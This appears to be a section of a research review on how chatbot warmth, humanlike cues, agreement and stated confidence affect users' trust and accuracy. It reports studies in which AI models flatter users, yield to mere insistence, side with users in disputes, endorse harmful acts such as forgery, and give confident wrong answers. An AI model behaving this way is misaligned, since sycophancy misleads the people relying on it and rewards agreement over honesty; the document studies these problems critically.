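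The results differed between countries. In Brazil, people reported more trust in the humanlike chatbot, wrote more and were more likely to see it as a friend. In Japan, the version with a humanlike presentation but a factual manner reduced reported trust and made people less keen to use the chatbot again. These analyses are exploratory. Each version had only about 100 users per country, so the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 or more. The researchers also compared three versions with the plainest one on six outcomes in six countries. About five of these 108 comparisons would look significant by chance even if the cues had no effect. The researchers describe the country results with due caution in the body of the paper, but state more flatly in the abstract that the effects depend on culture. A larger experiment in Brazil and Japan could settle whether they do.

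### False health claims and the option to check them

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar studied a chatbot that gives false information about health. Their work draws on the machine heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge information by the fact that it came from a machine. Some people assume that a machine is more objective and accurate than a human, while others assume that it lacks intuition and human judgement. Communication researchers call the second assumption the negative machine heuristic.

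*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes the experiment for Pennsylvania State University, where Sundar works. The researchers told 477 participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant chose a question from a list, and the chatbot gave a false answer in either a more or a less conversational style. One false answer was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. The more conversational version weakened the negative machine heuristic, and its users found the false information more credible.

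Every answer was false, so a higher credibility rating was always a worse judgement. This makes the result easier to interpret than the one about voices, but its size is unclear because McVerry gives no figures for it. "More credible" could mean that many people believed the ginger claim or that nearly everyone rejected it a little less firmly.

Liao and Sundar also tested whether a way of checking answers would help. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Others had to click a button to check the answer before continuing. A third group had a similar button but could ignore it, and a comparison group had none of these features. The icon alone did not help. Trust fell only among people who clicked to check, and they were also less likely to accept the false claims. When checking was optional, nearly half of the participants did it.

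The people who clicked may already have been more suspicious. Suppose half of all users are doubters who would rate the credibility of a false claim at 2 out of 7, and the other half are believers who would rate it at 6. Without a button, the average rating is 4. If only the doubters click a button that has no effect on anyone's rating, the average among those who click is 2, and the button appears to have cut trust by half.

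*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. Among people using a chatbot to search for information, whether they checked an answer depended on their own characteristics. Some always checked and others never did. Access to fact-checking tools did not stop people from relying on the chatbot, and a warm tone made them more likely to agree with its incorrect answers. People who consulted additional AI sources were right more often, but they too had chosen to do so and may already have been more careful.

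Prior doubt probably doesn't explain all of what Liao and Sundar found. In the example with the useless button, people with the button give an average rating of 4, the same as people without it. McVerry reports that users who could verify the information were more sceptical. If that holds for everyone who had a button, including those who ignored it, then checking must have had some effect, because buttons were assigned at random. The group that had to click offers an even better comparison, since everyone in it had to check before going on, whether or not they had doubts. Comparing its results with those of the group without a button would show how checking affects people who wouldn't otherwise have done it.

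Trust fell among participants who clicked, as it should when a fact-check shows that a false claim is unsupported. But no participant got a true answer, so the experiment can't show whether the tool helps people spot false claims or just makes them suspicious of everything.

### An assistant that argues with experts

Sundar thinks conversational answers are persuasive partly because they fit the user's exact question and so seem tailored. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) tested a stronger kind of tailoring along with a warm tone, and neither made the chatbot more persuasive.

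The researchers asked 407 people in Britain to imagine a city called Harborview that was planning a flood barrier. In the scenario, a group of experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Afterwards, participants decided on the budget and rated their confidence again.

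The assistant used the same arguments with everyone. In its warm versions, it greeted people, praised their questions and added emojis. In its tailored versions, it mentioned the person's job, studies or hobbies and drew analogies from them. A nurse, for example, might get a comparison with a hospital ward. The table shows how far people moved away from the experts.

| Version of the assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Switched to rejection, among those who first approved |
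|---|---|---|
| Neutral, untailored | 11.5 points | 60% |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 points | 54% |
| Warm, untailored | 4.0 points | 58% |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 points | 56% |

The neutral, untailored assistant lowered confidence in the experts the most. Adding either warmth or tailoring alone reduced this effect by over 7 points. With both, the effect recovered enough that it was no longer statistically distinguishable from the neutral, untailored assistant's. The researchers suggest that praise and personal references may have looked like attempts to persuade, and that the analogies, which added about 21 words to an answer but no information about the budget, may have diluted the argument. They tested neither explanation. People did find the neutral assistant warmer when it tailored its answers, but they didn't find its argument any stronger.

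The decisions show no such pattern. In every group, between 54% and 60% of those who had approved the budget changed their minds, and chance could easily produce differences that small. Style may still have affected decisions, because each group contained only around 70 people who had first approved, and the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of ten percentage points.

Yazan and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to defer to an AI assistant than to an expert. Only 9.5% of participants who first rejected the budget switched to approving it, which gives the conclusion some support because it suggests that people weren't simply changing their minds at random. But the assistant always spoke after the experts, who had no chance to reply. Every participant also talked to an assistant, and some of those who changed their minds would presumably have done so after reading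 the same objections on paper.

More importantly, the task had no right answer, because the city was fictional and the researchers deliberately gave neither the experts nor the assistant the truth. Someone who switched after hearing the counterarguments may have been misled or have thought carefully about them. The experiment therefore measures how much a chatbot can sway people, but can't show whether anyone relied on it too much.

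Participants who reported knowing more about AI had less trust in the assistant's honesty and lack of bias, yet they were more likely to follow its advice. They may have been overconfident in their ability to judge its arguments, or they may have found the arguments good while doubting the source, which would be reflective use rather than overreliance.

### Seeing a chatbot as human, and seeing it as intelligent

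People differ in how human the same chatbot seems to them. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) examined these differences in an experiment with 1,256 people who consulted a simulated financial adviser. The adviser had either a photograph of a man or a picture of a computer, went by "David" or a code name such as "bot#156", and wrote in a friendly or machinelike style. Participants received a concrete investment recommendation, then rated the adviser and the risk of following its advice.

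The friendly style made the adviser seem a little more human, by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale. The photograph had a smaller, borderline effect and the name had none. None of the cues, alone or combined, detectably changed trust in the adviser's competence or emotional trust, which is confidence based on a sense of warmth and goodwill. But people who saw the adviser as more human tended to trust it more, with correlations of 0.39 for trust in its competence and 0.59 for emotional trust (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

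Reani and colleagues explain this by proposing that the cues make the adviser seem human, and that seeming human produces trust. The lack of a detected effect of the cues on trust doesn't refute this explanation, because the expected effect is small. Each extra point of perceived humanness went with about 0.4 points of emotional trust, so a style that adds 0.29 points of humanness should add about 0.12 points of trust. That is a tenth of a standard deviation, and an experiment of this size would fail to detect an effect that small more than half the time.

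It doesn't support the chain either. Although people were randomly assigned an adviser, their ratings of how human it seemed were not randomized. Someone who already likes AI may rate an adviser as lifelike, competent and kind, and someone in a bad mood may rate it low on all three, so the ratings can rise and fall together without one causing another. The same ambiguity affects the researchers' claim that seeming human lowers perceived risk by raising trust, because that claim comes from a statistical model of these ratings. In the raw data, people who saw the adviser as more human thought its recommendation slightly riskier.

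In their 2024 experiment on voices, Cohn and colleagues also found a gap between cues and perceptions. People who thought the system more human rated it as more trustworthy, but neither the voice nor the word "I" changed trustworthiness ratings. A survey that measured only how human a chatbot seems and how much people trust it would find a strong link in both cases. That link would not show that removing the name and the friendly tone would make people more careful.

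"Human" also covers several traits. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) separated intelligence, such as memory and reasoning, from experience, such as fear and happiness. They asked 410 Americans how capable ChatGPT was of each. In another part of the session, participants answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw one attributed to ChatGPT and decided whether to change their own. The attributed answers came from people who had taken the same quiz earlier, so the researchers could control their accuracy.

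In Colombatto and colleagues' study, participants adopted ChatGPT's advice 58% of the time when it contradicted them. Those who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent took its advice more often, while those who credited it with more capacity for experience took it slightly less often. The researchers found strong evidence that people who thought ChatGPT was more conscious did not take its advice more often, and at most a weak tendency for them to take it less often. However, these people reported more trust in ChatGPT in general. If the researchers had only asked about trust, they would have concluded that people who thought ChatGPT was more conscious also relied on it more.

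Switching answers barely changed participants' accuracy, which was 62.7% before the advice and 63.1% after it. The questions had two options, so whenever a participant disagreed with the advice, exactly one of them was right. Because the advice was about as accurate as the participants, each was right in about half of the disagreements, and participants couldn't expect to gain by switching unless they had some idea of which advice was good. They had little chance to learn this because the experiment didn't tell them the correct answers, and they followed the advice as readily in the second half as in the first.

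These are correlations too, so telling people that a chatbot is less intelligent might not make them more careful. The results may also be specific to questions about populations, where feelings are irrelevant. Colombatto and colleagues note that a capacity for emotion could matter more when someone asks for relationship advice, the kind of use that most concerns Turkle.

### Why the results clash

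The experiments differ in more than their cues, as the table shows.

| Experiment | Humanlike cues | What the chatbot offered | Effect of the cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohn and colleagues (2024) | Voice, "I" | Prewritten answers on five topics | Voice raised accuracy ratings slightly |
| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | Name, slang, warmth | Small talk | None on money entrusted |
| Liao and Sundar | Conversational style | False health claims | Raised credibility |
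| Yazan and colleagues, *The Decision to Verify* | Warmth | Search answers, some of them wrong | Raised agreement with wrong answers |
| Yazan and colleagues, *Personalized to Persuade* | Warmth, tailoring | Arguments with no right answer | Each alone reduced persuasion; none detected on decisions |
| Reani and colleagues | Photograph, name, friendly style | Investment advice | None detected on trust |

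The results conflict partly because the experiments measured different outcomes. A voice raised ratings of individual answers but not the overall rating of the system. In the flood experiment, the cues changed people's confidence in the experts without a detectable change in their decisions. A yes-or-no decision can miss a small effect, because someone's confidence can drop by several points without changing their decision. The amount of money in the trust game was a finer measure and still didn't change, but it reflected whether people expected the chatbot to share its winnings, which is a different question. A humanlike style could therefore make particular claims more believable without changing people's general opinion of the chatbot.

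The choice of outcome doesn't explain everything, since agreeing with a wrong answer is closer to a decision than to an opinion, and warmth increased it. In both experiments with clearly harmful results, the chatbot gave wrong answers. Style may matter most when people can't easily judge the content. People who don't know whether a health claim is true may rely on its tone more than people who can judge an argument about a budget on its merits. Yazan and colleagues mention that in their earlier study, warmth increased acceptance mainly when people were uncertain. This explanation seems the most promising, but it doesn't fit perfectly because participants knew nothing about Harborview either.

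The stakes do not reliably predict how much the cues affect people's judgements. The cues had more effect in conversations about health than in small talk about food, which is less serious. But in the 2024 experiment, participants considered errors about medication and health disorders risky, and the voice raised accuracy ratings less for medication than for most other topics and more for health disorders. Most participants also faced no real stakes. They did not take the ginger or invest their savings on David's advice, and only in the trust game could the chatbot's behaviour cost them money.

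Speech may be a special case because a voice accompanies every word of an answer, while a name or a photograph is easy to ignore once the conversation starts. All of the experiments except Cohn's used text alone, so they provide little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot aloud.

Culture is the weakest of the explanations, because the results conflict even within a single country. Reani and colleagues found no effect on trust in a sample that was over 90% American, and Cohn and colleagues found none on overall trustworthiness in an entirely American sample. If people in Brazil and Japan do react in opposite ways, their reactions could still partly cancel out in an international average and hide real effects.

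The experiments differ in several of these respects at once, so comparing them can't show which one matters. A better test would give people right and wrong answers to questions of varying difficulty, in both a plain and a humanlike style, and count how many right and wrong answers they accepted in each style. If the humanlike style raised acceptance of right and wrong answers equally, it would mostly help users of a chatbot that is nearly always right, but if it mainly raised acceptance of wrong answers, it would harm even those users.

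## Tests of whether warm and agreeable chatbots are accurate

A friendly manner makes some chatbot answers more believable, which would matter little if friendly chatbots were also more accurate. Language models retrained to sound warmer made more mistakes, though researchers disagree about how much of the increase the warmth caused. When researchers compared chatbots' advice on personal disputes with the judgments of people who had no stake in them, the chatbots sided with users so readily that their agreement is weak evidence that the user is right.

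### Five models retrained to sound warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, retrained five models released in 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and two sizes of Meta's Llama. They started with 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had donated to a public collection. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies in a warmer style while preserving their meaning and accuracy, then fine-tuned each model on the results. Human raters found the retrained models warmer than the originals.

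Each original model and its warm version then answered the same questions about trivia, popular misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The researchers used 500 questions from each set, except for conspiracy theories, which had 125. They reworded the medical exam questions as a worried relative might ask them, so that "a 15-year-old boy" might become "my brother". The warm versions' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points for medicine, 8.4 for misconceptions, 5.4 for conspiracy theories and 4.9 for trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points after adjusting for differences between models and question sets, so if an original model got 20 questions in 100 wrong, its warm version would get about 27 wrong.

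The paper's abstract gives a much larger increase, 10 to 30 points, although the average increase was below 10 points on each of the four sets. Individual models may have done much worse than average, and some remarks by users widened the gap, so the range probably describes the worst combinations of model and situation. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers calculated this range. In their announcement for the Oxford Internet Institute, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote that warmth makes chatbots "up to 30% less accurate". Few readers would guess from this that the average was seven extra errors per hundred questions.

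The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions to imitate real conversations. The table shows how many more errors the warm versions made than the originals.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by the warm versions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the chatbot, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

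Anger, happiness and expressions of closeness made no clear difference. The researchers illustrate the worst case with a user who feels down about everything and says the Earth is flat. The warm model replies with sympathy and agreement.

Sycophancy can't account for all of the extra errors, because most of the gap was already there on plain questions, where the user had offered no opinion to agree with. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that models learn from human writing that kind people often avoid contradicting each other. That could explain why a warm model endorses a popular misconception or a sad user's mistake, but it doesn't as easily explain why the model would get a trivia question wrong.

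Ordinary tests would not have revealed most of the damage from the retraining. The warm versions scored about as well as the originals on mathematics problems and a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and they refused harmful requests about as often. The one exception was the smaller Llama, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge.

### Warmth or retraining?

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever style it teaches, so as a control, the researchers retrained the three largest models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, and were consistently lower than the warm versions'. The warm versions also wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the gap only from 7.43 to 6.99 points. Instructing models to be warm,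 without retraining them, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the earlier study needed another control, in which models are retrained on the same conversations with the original replies unchanged. They took 15,870 conversations from the same source and retrained three small models on both neutral and warm versions. Neutral retraining often lowered scores as much as warm retraining did. Llama's score on the misconception questions fell from 74% to 65% with either version. DeepSeek's trivia score fell from 49% to 44% with warm replies, but to 35% with neutral ones. Across the three models and the four question sets that both papers used, the warm version scored higher than the neutral one in seven of twelve comparisons, lower in four and the same in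 one. Shi and colleagues mainly blame the declines on the mismatch between long training conversations and short test questions.

This is a serious objection for small models. Ibrahim and colleagues ran no cold control on their two smallest models, and the smaller Llama had also lost general knowledge. For larger models, the cold control is still evidence against the objection, because a mismatch in the conversations should have harmed the cold versions too. Shi and colleagues also posed the misconception and medical questions as multiple choice, a format in which Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models had mostly kept their scores.

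Some of Shi and colleagues' own results suggest that warmth does some harm. They built a second training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions, and it did much less damage overall than the first set, even with warm replies. But the warm versions of all three models scored below the originals, by 23, 9 and 13 points, on a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it otherwise states. For all three models, versions that used the warm tone only for emotional support scored higher than the fully warm ones. The test has only 125 questions, so the 9-point drop could be due to chance, but the 23-point drop is unlikely to be.

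The papers' findings on emotional users also differ. When Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to questions, the original Llama's accuracy on medical reasoning fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes suggested crisis support instead of answering. The accuracy of the warm version from the second training set fell only from 53% to 49%. Sadness may therefore reduce a chatbot's accuracy in more than one way, and warm models aren't always affected more.

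Training a chatbot to be warm can reduce its accuracy, but the loss depends on the training material and the model. The 7.43-point figure is best read as the result of one common way of making a chatbot friendlier.

### Agreement in newer models

None of these experiments retrained a current leading model. The closest test of recent models measures sycophancy in conversation. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In each of 500 scenarios, an AI playing the user sent five messages and pressed for a favoured answer or shared something personal. In one illustration, a team leader wants to complain about a colleague who missed a deadline, and the leader insists, without evidence, that the delay was deliberate. An AI judge scored whether the model yielded to or flattered the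 user and, separately, whether it ignored or distorted the user's feelings.

With an ordinary prompt, the models failed 26% to 64% of the scenarios that tested for sycophancy. These rates are probably higher than everyday use would produce, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and favoured one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models tested, had failed. The most common failure was giving in when the user merely insisted. No model held on to its position after the user supplied good evidence against it.

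Users could not have identified the less sycophantic models by looking for colder ones. Grok 4.6 had the lowest sycophancy rate (26%) and was also the coldest, failing 26% of the scenarios about the user's feelings. GPT-6 Astra, however, had nearly the same sycophancy rate (27%) and failed under 1% of those scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash also failed few of them (5.5%), but its sycophancy rate was 64%.

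When the researchers told Gemini to put accuracy first, its sycophancy rate fell to 7% but its coldness rate rose to 42%. A prompt that asked for both firmness and proportionate warmth cut sycophancy to 25% and left almost no coldness. This shows that a model can become firmer without becoming colder, though the prompt may work less well elsewhere because the researchers had tuned it to their own scoring rules.

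Companies report similar progress from their own tests. According to BGR's *AI Personality Changes*, OpenAI made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" in 2025 after users found it too formal, and saw no rise in sycophancy. In a 2026 study of conversations where people sought personal guidance, Anthropic found half as much sycophancy about relationships in Claude Opus 4.7 as in Opus 4.6. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Claude Cuts Sycophancy 50% in New Relationship Guidance Models* adds that Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of the rest. Anthropic says this is because Claude's training for empathy makes it hard to stay neutral when it hears only one side and the user objects.

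### Siding with the user in personal disputes

A chatbot can flatter someone without endorsing a false statement. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot answers "You did what's right for you", it disagrees with the user's words but approves of the user's conduct. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) call this social sycophancy in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They measured it in 11 models of the GPT-4o generation, using requests for advice, descriptions of harmful acts, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had voted against the writer of every post used.

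The models took the writer's side in 51% of these disputes, but they rarely said outright that the writer was right. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) quotes a reply to a man who had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The reply called his actions "unconventional" and credited him with "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

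Cheng and colleagues' best-known figure is that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This appears to be a difference in percentage points, although most readers would take it to mean about one and a half times as often. On requests for advice, people approved of the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 points higher, or about 87%. On the Reddit disputes, the researchers had chosen posts for which the human rate was zero, so the models' rate of 51% made a gap of 51 points.

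The 47% endorsement rate for harmful acts, by contrast, overstates how often the models endorsed them, because it leaves out replies that took no clear side. A typical model took a side on only about 1,400 of the 6,560 descriptions, so it clearly endorsed roughly a tenth of the total. That is still worrying, since the acts include forging a supervisor's signature.

In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a July 2026 letter in *Science*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the comparison between chatbots and people. Meng pointed out that people flatter each other too, and that highly rated online comments may not resemble what someone hears from the people around them, according to Simanaitis Says' *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026). Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that no single comparison suits a chatbot, because people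 use it as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They had chosen strangers without a stake because many users expect neutrality, and judgements from paid online workers gave similar results. They left open whether friends would side with the user as often as the models do. If friends do, a chatbot is no worse than a friend in this respect, but it still doesn't give an outside opinion to users who want one.

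Meng's objection doesn't affect the three experiments in which Cheng and colleagues tested how agreement affects people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a Reddit dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. Participants in all three then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

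| Experiment | Participants | Effect of agreement on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machinelike style | 804 | +2.04 points | −1.45 points |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points | −1.03 points |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points | −0.49 points |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had met with disapproval, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had met with agreement.

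Neither a humanlike style nor the label "AI" detectably changed how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. People trusted the same reply less when they believed AI had written it, but it swayed them just as much. This result is relevant to laws that require chatbots to identify themselves.

Agreement raised trust in the chatbot's ability and integrity by 6% to 9%, while a warm style had no overall effect on either, as in most earlier experiments on tone. But agreement raised trust in the chatbot's integrity by 0.57 points less when the reply was warm than when it was machinelike. The margin of error nearly includes zero, so this difference may not hold up, but it would make sense if approval in a dry tone sounds more like a judgment and less like flattery. Agreement had a larger effect on participants who thought the adviser more objective, although they may have differed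 from the others in other ways. According to Stanford University, people rated the agreeable and disagreeable chatbots equally objective.

The experiments compared agreement only with disapproval, so they can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval. This is a minor problem for the imagined disputes, where the disapproving reply matched the readers' verdict, but a bigger one for the live chats, because nobody knows who was at fault. A chatbot that condemns everyone is no more accurate than one that always approves, and some participants who became surer of themselves may have been right.

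### What a user can infer

A chatbot's warmth is nearly useless for deciding which of its answers to accept, because the developer sets its general tone and it will usually be just as warm when it is wrong as when it is right. Warmth isn't much help in choosing between chatbots either. Ibrahim and colleagues' results give a reason to prefer the less warm of two versions of the same model, but users rarely have that choice, and a warm version of a strong model may easily be more accurate than a cold version of a weak one.

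Users may also mistake a lack of criticism for warmth. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants rated critical replies as the least warm. Adding more approval did not keep making replies seem warmer, except in conflicts about personal relationships, where the most flattering replies seemed warmer still. Participants noticed the flattery and rated it higher when a reply contained more of it. Noticing flattery may not be enough to resist it, though, and users who avoid chatbots that feel cold may be avoiding the ones that disagree with them.

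A chatbot's agreement is some evidence that a user is right, but its criticism is stronger evidence that the user is wrong. Suppose 200 people bring disputes to a chatbot and half of them are in the wrong. It sides with 51 of the 100 who are wrong, the same rate as the models on Reddit, and with an invented figure of 90 of the 100 who are right. Of the 141 people it supports, 90 are right, so its support raises a user's chance of being right from 50% to only 64%. Of the 59 people it criticises, 49 are wrong, so its criticism raises the chance of being wrong from 50% to 83%. Agreement from a newer model that flatters less would be more informative. But a user who orders a chatbot to be brutally honest may get criticism regardless of the facts, which would make the criticism weak evidence too.

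On factual questions, both the warm and the original models made more errors when the user first stated a wrong answer. A chatbot's agreement with a user's guess is therefore weaker evidence for it than the same answer from a chatbot that hadn't been given the guess.

### Why ratings can reward the wrong behaviour

Companies use people's ratings to train chatbots and to choose between versions, and people rate agreement highly. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants judged the agreeable replies 9% to 15% better in quality and were 13% more inclined to return to the chatbot that gave them. They gave these ratings straight after reading a reply or finishing a chat, before they could find out whether the advice had helped them. The other person in the dispute, who might have received an apology, did not rate the replies. A model trained on such ratings will tend to agree more.

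In 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and then withdrew it for being too sycophantic. OpenAI later wrote that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and had probably contributed to the sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it, and the results of the company's standard behaviour tests looked good. Some expert testers were uneasy about the model's tone, but OpenAI had not asked its testers to look specifically for sycophancy.

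A company that measures sycophancy directly can train its models against it, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.7 with artificial conversations about relationships. But direct measures can fail in the same way as ratings. Pulipaka and colleagues ask developers not to train models on the scores from their test, because a model could learn to satisfy the AI judge's interpretation of ten rules without becoming more honest.

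## Experiments on stated confidence, explanations and sources

Warmth and agreement are poor guides to whether an answer is right, but replies contain other possible clues, such as an admission of doubt, an explanation, a link to a source or a display of the model's "thinking". A clue helps only if it differs between right and wrong answers and users respond to the difference. In experiments since 2024, links to sources have helped users most, although most people never click them. Explanations make people more likely to accept an answer whether it is right or wrong.

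### Two ways to score confidence

Researchers can score a user's estimates on calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, or on discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination is close to what Lee and See call resolution.

Suppose a user estimates how likely each of 20 chatbot answers is to be right. The user gives ten of them 90%, and seven of those are right. The other ten get 60%, and five of those are right. The estimates are 20 points too high in the first group and 10 in the second, so the average calibration error is 15 points.

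To measure discrimination, researchers compare every right answer with every wrong one and count how often the right answer got the higher estimate. In the example, 12 right answers and 8 wrong ones make 96 pairs. The right answer has the higher estimate in 35 pairs, the wrong one in 15, and the other 46 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives a score of 58 out of 96, or 0.60. Someone who guessed would score 0.5 on average, and someone who discriminated perfectly would score 1.

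If a general warning about chatbots lowered all the estimates by 15 points, the calibration error would fall to 5 points. The discrimination score would still be 0.60, because the estimates would stay in the same order. The user would have a more realistic view of the chatbot overall but would be no better at picking out its mistakes.

### The model's confidence and the user's

A language model computes a probability for each answer it could give, but chatbots rarely display these numbers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these probabilities with the confidence of people who saw only the model's words. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers recorded the probability each model assigned to its own answer, then showed 122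 people the questions and the models' explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

The models' internal probabilities had discrimination scores of 0.75 to 0.78, while the people scored 0.59 to 0.60, about the same as the user in the example. The probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were doubtful, but little of it reached the reader. People also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. With GPT-3.5, their calibration error was about 29 points whether or not they considered themselves knowledgeable about the subject.

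The overestimate may be larger than in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. The models got only 50% to 63% of the questions right, so people who expected the models' usual accuracy would have guessed too high. That expectation can't explain the poor discrimination, which depends only on the order of the estimates.

A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length of the explanations, which opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". A typical long explanation from GPT-3.5 had 115 words and a short one had 34, while some replies gave no explanation. Longer explanations made people more confident but didn't help them spot errors, as the average discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

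The opening phrases changed people's confidence in the intended direction. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the phrase matched the model's internal probability, to simulate a chatbot that reports its confidence honestly. People's calibration and discrimination were better in these cases, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most lacked the knowledge to improve on the model, and learning that an answer is doubtful is useful mainly to people who can look it up or do without it. Across the experiments, people who overruled the model were right 33% of the time, whereas the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time.

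Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model with informative probabilities would write overconfident explanations, but they tested neither. People who rate replies during training may prefer long, confident explanations. Once a model has written an answer, the most likely next words may also be ones that support it.

### Do newer models state their confidence accurately?

The models in that study are now several generations old, so its figures for them are outdated. Its findings about readers are probably less so. Users can now ask a chatbot how sure it is, and the best models give informative replies.

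ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models for an answer and a percentage on 200 questions with four options each. Some questions needed careful calculation or spatial reasoning. Others asked for a particular word in a famous book, or for something the model had no way of knowing, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The researchers used the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome. A model that states 90% confidence gets 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, and lower scores are better. Someone who guesses at random and honestly states 25% each time would average 0.1875.

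Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both scoring 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Claude Opus 4.6 was right more often when it stated higher confidence. Five of the 15 models scored worse than the honest guesser because they lost more from confident mistakes than they gained from what they knew.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, and did worse than Google's previous generation. Its stated confidence was nearly always either about 25% or at least 80%. Within each generation, larger models did better than smaller ones, so a company's small, cheap models may give much less dependable percentages than its larger ones.

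The Brier score also improves with accuracy, so a good score doesn't prove good calibration. It also can't show how far models have improved since GPT-3.5, because ffrench-Constant and colleagues used different questions and a different measure from Steyvers and colleagues. The test predates the leading models of autumn 2026. Training can help, though. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a model trained to state its confidence gave low figures for most of its errors and reasoned as accurately as before training.

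Researchers got these percentages by asking the models for them. Kelly and colleagues found that doubt is less common in ordinary replies, even when the answer is wrong.

### "I'm not sure, but"

When a chatbot does express doubt, it usually does so in words. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested how people respond to this by giving 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. Three groups saw answers from an invented AI search engine, which was right on four of the questions, and a fourth group had no AI. Everyone could search the web. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me that". For another, half began with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

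| Group | Gave the AI's answer | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without expressions of doubt | 81% | 64% | 33% |
| AI with "I'm not sure, but" | 75% | 73% | 48% |
| AI with "It's not clear, but" | 78% | 68% | 40% |
| No AI | 58% | 74% | 65% |

When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly. Impersonal expressions of doubt had smaller effects that could be due to chance. On questions the AI got wrong, people without access to it did best, probably because 93% of them reported searching the web, compared with 19% of those who saw the AI's answers with no doubt expressed.

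There is only weak evidence that the word "I" makes an admission of doubt more effective. A direct comparison of the first-person and impersonal phrases found no significant difference in agreement or accuracy. Within each group, the impersonal phrase made more difference, reducing agreement from 85% on answers without it to 71% on answers with it, compared with a drop from 80% to 73% for the first-person phrase. Perhaps "I'm not sure" lowered people's opinion of the whole system, so that they also doubted the answers it gave without hedging. They were less willing to use the system again, which fits this explanation.

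The expressions of doubt appeared at random, equally often on right and wrong answers. They helped because people were accepting too many answers from a system that was wrong half the time. With the impersonal phrase, people gave about 12 fewer correct answers for every 100 questions the AI got right, and about 15 more for every 100 it got wrong. At those rates, the phrase improves overall accuracy only if more than about 43% of the hedged answers are wrong. In a dependable chatbot, expressions of doubt would do more harm than good unless they were limited to the answers most likely to be wrong.

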